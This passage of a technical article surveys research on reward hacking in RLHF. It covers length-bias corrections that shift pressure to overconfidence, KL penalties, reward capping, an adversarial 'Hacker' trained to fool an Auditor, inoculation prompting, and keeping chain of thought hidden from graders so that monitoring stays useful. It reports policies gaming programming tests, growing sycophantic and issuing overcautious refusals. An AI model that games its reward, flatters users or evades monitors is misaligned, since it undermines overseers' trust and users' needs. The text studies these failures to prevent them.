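The reliance on length is g₁, and the basic correction subtracts its contribution:

new reward = reward − g₁ × length

On the texts used to fit the correction, the new reward has no linear reliance on length, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. A developer who checks the correction on those same texts will therefore always find that it worked.

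The estimated reliance also depends on which texts the developer uses to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward whose slope with length differs between short and long answers. With one audit set, the estimated reliance on length was 1.0, and subtracting it lowered the trained policy's true reward by 0.10. With an audit set of shorter answers, the estimate was −1.4, so the correction added a reward for length, and the true reward rose by 0.14.

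### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised for the original reward with one optimised for the corrected reward. They look at the change in true reward and at the average level of every other spurious feature (a feature with no effect of its own on the true reward).

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
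|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The small example is a harmful substitution. A contaminated success, in which the policy improves overall while a second bias grows, is easy to mistake for a clean one. The next round of training then starts with that second bias.

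Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction will improve the true reward. Or the feature may have carried real information about quality, in which case no weaker correction will help. The developer can tell which by trying several strengths between zero and full removal.

Any change in a second feature counts, so these categories are broader than the word "substitution" suggests. If correcting for length also made answers less sycophantic, the result would count as a "contaminated success" at best, although most developers would welcome it.

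### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general prompts, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a fixed penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. At each penalty strength, they trained four policies for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. The table gives the averages.

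| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

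The open questions come from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and the policy had to state how likely its answer was to be right. With the strongest penalty, the policy gave shorter responses and did as well as before on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, it became less accurate, more confident and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (measured here by AUC). Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain them.

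Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words. The reward model also discourages it, since it penalised hedged correct answers in tests by Fein and colleagues.

The evidence that the policy lost accuracy is stronger than the evidence that the pressure moved to confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence more strongly in the trained policy's responses. Some of the accuracy loss could be overcorrection, if the penalty also discouraged words that helped the policy reach the right answer.

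They also didn't count refusals, though an increase in refusals would be another kind of substitution. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with a reference answer, but such a grader would presumably mark a refusal as wrong too. Refusals are a real possibility. Miao and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of penalty with another reward model and three other policies, and found that the remaining reward hacking took the form of overcautious refusals.

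The results are imprecise because the experiment used only four seeds. The 95% interval for accuracy on open questions at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and Lamparth and colleagues consider the results at penalty 4 inconclusive. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that substitution can happen in ordinary training but not how often it does.

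### Which bias grows next

Correcting a bias toward one feature can shift pressure only to features linked to it. Sycophancy is plausibly linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the post. A reward that favours short answers might therefore favour endorsement too.

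Sycophancy can also increase with length. Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either a preference for longer responses or a preference for sycophancy made it worse on both. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to a user who challenged a correct answer. A correlation between two features in existing responses is a reason to monitor the second feature, but it doesn't reliably predict how training will change it.

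### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

In the small example, correcting for length reduced accuracy. Suppose a different policy starts out writing two responses equally often: C, which is short, hedged and correct, and D, which is long, hedged and wrong. With the original reward, both earn 1 point and half the answers are correct. Without the length point, D earns nothing, and the share of correct answers rises to 73%.

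The reward model and the correction are the same for both policies, so any score a developer computes from them on a fixed set of texts is also the same. Yet the correction harms one policy and helps the other. Lamparth and colleagues generalize this observation into a theorem about every such score.

The theorem first covers any score computed from properties of the fixed texts, including their features, their original and corrected rewards, and even their true rewards, which real benchmarks don't have. Ranking accuracy, win rates, style-adjusted accuracy and the correlation between reward and length are all scores of this kind. None of them depends on which policy the developer will train.

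The trained policy, however, also depends on its starting point. It is enough, then, to find starting policies that lead to different outcomes when everything else is identical. Lamparth and colleagues construct four, using a true reward that consists of correctness alone and a reward model that adds up length, confidence and correctness. All three features follow a normal distribution with the same spread. In this construction, removing length changes the average of each other feature by

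−(correlation of the feature with length in the starting policy) / β

The four policies differ only in those correlations. The table shows the results with β at 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
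| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the third row, any positive correlation below 0.5 with correctness would work.) A score on the fixed texts is the same in all four rows, so it can't show which row applies. Adding more test texts or categories of bias doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the larger test.

In the third row, confidence falls along with the true reward, which most people wouldn't call a shift towards overconfidence. But the proof doesn't depend on the broad definition. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead, confidence rises by 0.5 and the change in true reward stays the same. A negative correlation is also more realistic, since language models often write longer, more hedged answers when they are uncertain.

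### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that such starting policies exist, but not that real ones differ as much as the four in the proof. It also assumes that the test texts don't come from the starting policy. If they do, a developer who knows β can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each text by e^(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

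Benchmark scores can still help predict policy quality despite the theorem. In a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, optimised a policy against each, and used the other reward models as a proxy for true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced noticeably different policies. A large difference in benchmark scores is informative, but corrections for a single bias often change accuracy by only a point or so.

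Scores based on rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the small example, doubling the rewards would raise the share of response A from 58% to 79%. Removing a feature usually changes how widely the rewards are spread, so a corrected reward model can produce a different policy partly for that reason.

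### What evidence would be enough

A second theorem gives conditions under which a developer can tell the outcomes apart. The developer needs responses from two optimised policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, and has to measure the true reward and every spurious feature in each set of responses. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes, and the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

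Of the items on that list, the true reward and a complete set of spurious features are hard to obtain. The true reward requires an answer key or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. A developer who tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy can conclude that pressure hasn't moved among those three, but it may have moved to formatting or to a feature nobody has thought of.

The division into spurious and relevant features is too simple for a feature like length. Length counts as relevant when a longer answer may explain more, but the classification then ignores any shift towards longer answers, even if the extra length is padding. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their method will miss some substitutions for this reason. The method also compares only averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy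 ones.

### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two existing corrections for length. One is the projection method of Fein and colleagues. The other, from Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many responses and subtracts it from the scores. The retest used best-of-64 selection on responses from a 1-billion-parameter model, scored by the five reward models Fein and colleagues examined.

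The curve method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across responses to all AlpacaEval prompts, which is the usual measure. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table gives the correlation within prompts for each reward model. The win rates compare the responses that the corrected and uncorrected reward models selected, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no difference.

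| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after curve method | Win rate, curve method | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Correcting for length bias can reverse it. Suppose rewards rise by 3 points per 100 words across all responses, mostly because of differences between prompts, but by only 1 point per 100 words among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 3 points per 100 words then leaves a penalty of 2 points per 100 words between answers to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter.

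On school mathematics, the curve method left all five reward models with a preference for longer solutions. In the four newer models, this preference was stronger than the original bias. Best-of-64 accuracy with AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Both methods made that reward model's selections worse on AlpacaEval, while projection improved the selections of the other four. The correlation across all prompts could not have predicted this. Even the correlation within prompts predicts it poorly, since Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest remaining bias but a slightly better win rate.

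These results are weaker evidence of substitution than the GRPO experiment. The curve method's effects on the win rate are small, and Lamparth and colleagues used the same untuned setting for every reward model. They didn't measure other features, so the losses could be due to overcorrection instead. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both this retest and the projection method, which performed better, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

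### What 30 papers on reducing bias reported

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show a clean success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two comes from the retest. Another 12 measured the trained or selected responses and found an improvement, but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed the true quality of a policy's responses.

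None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect. Results on length alone do not settle whether the pressure shifted to another feature. For example, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) trained a reward model on pairs that separate length from content, and reports less length bias and a policy with more concise, content-focused answers. The policies in the GRPO experiment also became more concise, but their accuracy on open questions fell.

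The survey doesn't show that most corrections fail. The 12 works that found better responses give some reason to think the benefits of a correction often outweigh the harm from any new bias that replaces the old one. For a developer who cares mainly about overall quality, a correction that succeeds but introduces another bias may be good enough, provided the measure of quality would detect the new bias.

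### The recommended tests and their cost

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction optimise a policy with it, by best-of-n selection or a short training run, and report the change in true quality. Proposers should also report how widely the rewards are spread before and after the correction, and any changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Because the outcome depends on the starting policy, they should repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. If true quality doesn't improve, they should try weaker versions of the correction.

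The main recommendation for benchmark designers is to score the responses of optimised policies as well as fixed pairs. Researchers who propose new methods could then compare results without each building their own test.

Testing one correction on two starting models with four seeds each takes 16 training runs, eight with the original reward and eight with the corrected one. Testing three weaker versions of the correction would add 24. Lamparth and colleagues could run their experiments on single rented processors because their policy had only 3 billion parameters, but few developers could afford 40 runs of a large model. Even 16 runs might not be enough, since four seeds per setting were too few to give a clear result at the middle penalty.

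Best-of-n selection takes much less compute because the developer can generate the responses once and score them with every version of the reward model. It would show whether a correction makes the reward model favour confident answers that are already common, but it could miss a habit that starts out rare and spreads over hundreds of training steps.

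## What can be changed in the training of the policy?

Developers can also change the policy's training to limit what it gains from the scorer's flaws. They can penalise movement away from the starting model, cap the reward, retrain the scorer as the policy changes, or alter the training prompts. Most of these measures reduce exploitation but also prevent some real improvement.

### Penalties and early stopping

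A KL penalty does not distinguish good changes in the policy from bad ones, so it can hold back improvement more than gaming. Suppose the starting model uses a list in 20% of its responses and solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 2 points for a list and 5 for a solution. With a penalty coefficient β of 1, the optimal policy uses lists 65% of the time but solves the problem only 13% of the time. The penalty favours behaviours that are already common in the starting model, and many features that raise a score are of this kind.

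Beigi and colleagues measured the trade-off when training Llama-3.1-8B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method. Adding a KL penalty prevented about two-fifths of the rise in sycophancy, but also about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness.

A stronger penalty can produce a better policy even when it lowers the proxy reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured its win rate (how often a judge preferred its response to the starting model's). Raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the win rate.

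Fu and colleagues also cite Kwa and colleagues (2024), who found that a KL penalty can fail when a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses score far too high. Suppose the starting model writes a bizarre response once in a million attempts, and the scorer gives it 1,000 points too many. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, but its KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.1 nats.

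Early stopping ends training before true quality falls. It saves compute but gives up any later improvement, and it requires developers to know when to stop. The best time to stop depends on which flaw the policy exploits. In the runs by Beigi and colleagues, proxy reward and true performance diverged late for sycophancy, earlier for length, and earliest and most abruptly when the policy learned to game programming tests. A policy that can exploit several flaws may therefore have no single good stopping point.

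### A second scorer for evaluation

The proxy reward often keeps rising after quality has peaked, so developers need another signal to decide when to stop training. If there is a rubric, they can use the policy's own probabilities. A more general option is a second scorer that never contributes to the reward, so that training doesn't push the policy towards that scorer's particular errors.

Fu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 in this way. They saved ten versions of the policy during each run and tested each on 256 prompts, and the judge compared each pair of responses in both orders. That takes 5,120 judgments per run, which use little compute compared with training. But with 256 prompts, a win rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so successive versions are often hard to tell apart.

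A held-out scorer can also share the training scorer's biases, as the Arena-Hard judge apparently did when it slightly preferred a self-praising policy. Fu and colleagues therefore checked their second judge, GPT-5-nano, against two of the researchers, who each labelled 200 pairs of responses. Their labels gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with the judge on about 75% of the pairs and with each other on 78%. All 200 pairs came from a training run with a capped reward, in which quality kept improving, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge detects exploitation.

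### Capping the reward

If a few responses score far too high, developers can limit the reward that any response receives. Suppose a response from the starting model scores 1 point and serves as a reference. The table shows two ways to set the limit for three other responses, using invented scores.

| Response | Original score | Ceiling of 5 | Sigmoid of lead over reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3 | 3 | 0.88 |
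| Better answer | 5 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Exploit | 11 | 5 | 1.00 |

The exploit originally leads the better answer by 6 points. The ceiling removes this lead completely, and the sigmoid reduces it to 0.02. Fu and colleagues call the second method Preference as Reward (PAR):

shaped reward = σ(reward − reference reward)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the response beats the reference. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, which is where training starts, and flattens as the policy improves. Bounded rewards also help PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a partial response will receive. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, which can lead to erratic updates.

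Fu and colleagues compared several methods after one pass through the training prompts. The table shows each method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval and its average response length as a multiple of the starting model's.

| Change to the reward | Win rate | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardised by the running mean and spread | 0.0% | 3.5 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
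| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a high reference score | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rises with the average reward, which increases when the policy finds an exploit. A ceiling is safer if it is tied to something the policy can't change, such as the starting model's responses.

These results exaggerate the benefit for a developer who stops training in time, because the policy trained without shaping had collapsed by the end of the run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version of the policy. PAR mainly helps by keeping quality high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. The training reward also levels off during this period, which gives developers a signal to stop. In further tests, PAR prevented a collapse in Gemma2-9B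 and Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B didn't collapse even without it.

The comparison also included ODIN, the method with a separate output for length. Its policy produced the longest responses, about four times the starting length, and had a win rate of zero. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, however, ODIN cut the average length for Llama-3.1-8B from 341 tokens to 192. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the training setup.

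Capping helps less with GRPO because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which can make the exploit's remaining lead of 0.02 count as much as the original 6 points. A ceiling removes the advantage only if it makes all the rewards in a group equal. Fu and colleagues also found a smaller effect with GRPO, but they attribute it to the absence of a critic.

A cap also can't remove a small, steady bias. One leading reward model adds an average of 0.39 points for bold text, which is well within the range where PAR is most sensitive, so the policy can still earn the bonus on every response.

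### Retraining the scorer on current outputs

Developers can instead pause training, collect new labels on the policy's latest responses, retrain the scorer and then resume. Some of these labels should compare a current response with an earlier one, because the scorer can't learn much about padding from two equally padded responses.

Fresh labels take a long time to collect and soon go out of date. If a comparison takes three minutes, 10,000 of them take 500 hours, and the policy starts to change again as soon as training resumes. Fresh labels also can't correct a bias that the annotators share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), cited by Fu and colleagues, found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people. If a feature appears mainly in the policy's good responses, as the keyword did in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, new labels may strengthen the scorer's preference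 for it.

Beigi and colleagues tested a version that doesn't need fresh human labels. They retrained a reward model once, using responses from a policy trained to exploit it, and then trained a new policy. This prevented about three-quarters of the rise in sycophancy, but again lost about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. The retrained reward model stayed fixed, so the new policy could still exploit any remaining flaws.

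### Adversarial Reward Auditing

To keep checking for exploitation during training, Beigi and colleagues developed Adversarial Reward Auditing. It first trains two models against a reward model that doesn't change. The adversary, which they call the Hacker, is a language model that learns to write responses with high scores without being caught. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine and not an exploit. The Hacker receives

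reward + 0.5 × log A − KL penalty

The logarithm is near zero when the Auditor trusts a response and strongly negative when it doesn't.

For genuine examples, the Auditor learns from responses that annotators preferred. Choosing examples of exploits is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. Beigi and colleagues select them with the score

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

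G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is 1 if, in the reward model's activations, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, and lower otherwise. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 7, so that G is 2. The suspicion is then 0.2 if C is 0.9, and 1.6 if C is 0.2.

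The Auditor initially updates once for every five updates of the Hacker, and later only when the Hacker is fooling it. A store of past exploits that the Auditor missed keeps it from forgetting them. In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed while a new policy trains on

gated reward = reward × A^γ

with γ at 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for programming. In a test on high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine responses an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, a genuine response with those averages keeps a reward of 0.72 and an exploit keeps 0.04. The multiplication makes sense only if rewards are positive, because moving a negative reward towards zero would help the exploit.

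The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The other two models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, gave similar results.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gamed tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
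| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor mostly lowers the reward of suspicious responses, whereas a KL penalty affects every response. The Auditor prevented over 90% of the rise in sycophancy while keeping nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. It was least effective in programming, where the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training.

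An Auditor also gave some protection against exploits it wasn't trained on. One trained only on sycophancy cut response length from 347 tokens to 178, but it reduced test gaming less, from 61.3% to 48.2%.

The Auditor may be less accurate than its best published figures. Its genuine examples come from a preference dataset and its exploits from the Hacker, so it could partly learn to recognise the source of a text, as Fomin's probes did. It can't rely on this alone, because every response in the second stage comes from the policy, and the gating still distinguished between them well enough to improve the results. In one test, the Auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of genuine responses and exploits, which implies an AUC of at least 0.85, but the reported AUCs are 0.79 to 0.84. The two sets of figures must come from different responses, and the reported AUCs may be more realistic.

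The method took about 72 hours on eight GPUs and requires access to the reward model's activations. It can't correct faults in the preference data, such as annotators' preference for flattery. Setting γ too high suppresses good responses along with exploits.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the reward or training data. Each prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove that request when they use the model. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to an instruction rather than as a general habit.

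Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give an approximate formula for the effect:

change without the request ≈ k × (level in the training data − level the untrained model shows with the request)

The factor k measures how well training with the request carries over to prompts without it, and was close to 1 in a small test. Suppose a model flatters users 10% of the time, and 90% of its training examples contain flattery. Ordinary training would raise the model's rate to about 90%. If the request alone makes the untrained model flatter users 80% of the time, training with it adds only 10 points, and the model ends up flattering users about 20% of the time without the request.

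In the reward-hacking experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on code that produced the expected output for one visible test but didn't solve the programming problem. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass that test, even if it failed on other inputs. Models trained with this request wrote more correct solutions and gamed the test less often than models trained without it. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, although every training example was a hack. The examples probably still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Prompts with unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and use.

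In an experiment on sycophancy, Gemma 2B was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a solution and the model praised and confirmed it. The user was always right in the training data, but the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Most training prompts that stated the user was correct, or told the model to behave as if the user were correct, reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task.

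The exact wording of the prompts mattered a great deal. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made one prompt much less effective. Prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise but not the agreement, so developers need to identify which part of a behaviour they want to prevent. They can test candidate prompts on the model before training, since prompts that produce more of the unwanted behaviour at that stage tend to work better. The correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The exception was Qwen-2-7B, which didn't follow the requests before training.

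Inoculation can also block a good trait that is linked to the bad one. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach a model empathy but not playfulness, asking for playful responses during training prevented it from learning either, probably because playful responses also tend to be empathetic. Two of six models became more willing to show the unwanted behaviour when asked. Early results suggest the protection may weaken with longer training.

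All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, so they are most relevant when developers reuse outputs that a flawed scorer selected, as OpenAI did with the goblin examples. In reinforcement learning, the request could also lead the policy to exploits it would otherwise rarely produce. Developers could avoid this by generating responses with the ordinary prompt and adding the request only when updating the model. Wichers and colleagues leave this to future work, but note that Azarbal and colleagues (2025) have tried a related method.

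### Training signal or independent check

Developers can also use a safety classifier's score as part of the reward. The policy then learns to give harmless answers itself, instead of relying on a filter to block harmful ones. It also learns the classifier's mistakes, so it can refuse innocent requests that the classifier wrongly flags. After this training, a good score from the same classifier is weaker evidence of safety, because optimisation may have changed the features the classifier detects more than it changed the policy's behaviour.

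Developers can train the policy with one classifier and reserve another, built from different data, for checking it. An Auditor that gates the reward is part of training, so developers who use one need other evidence that exploitation has stopped. Beigi and colleagues had such evidence from separate tests of sycophancy and programming.

OpenAI makes a similar separation for its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, while hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. Hiding it is meant to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier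 AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Independent monitoring takes compute and staff time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Alerts like these put much less pressure on the policy than a reward does, but they still put some on it if developers keep changing the training until the alerts stop.

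The separation can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. OpenAI presented evidence that the error hadn't made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.
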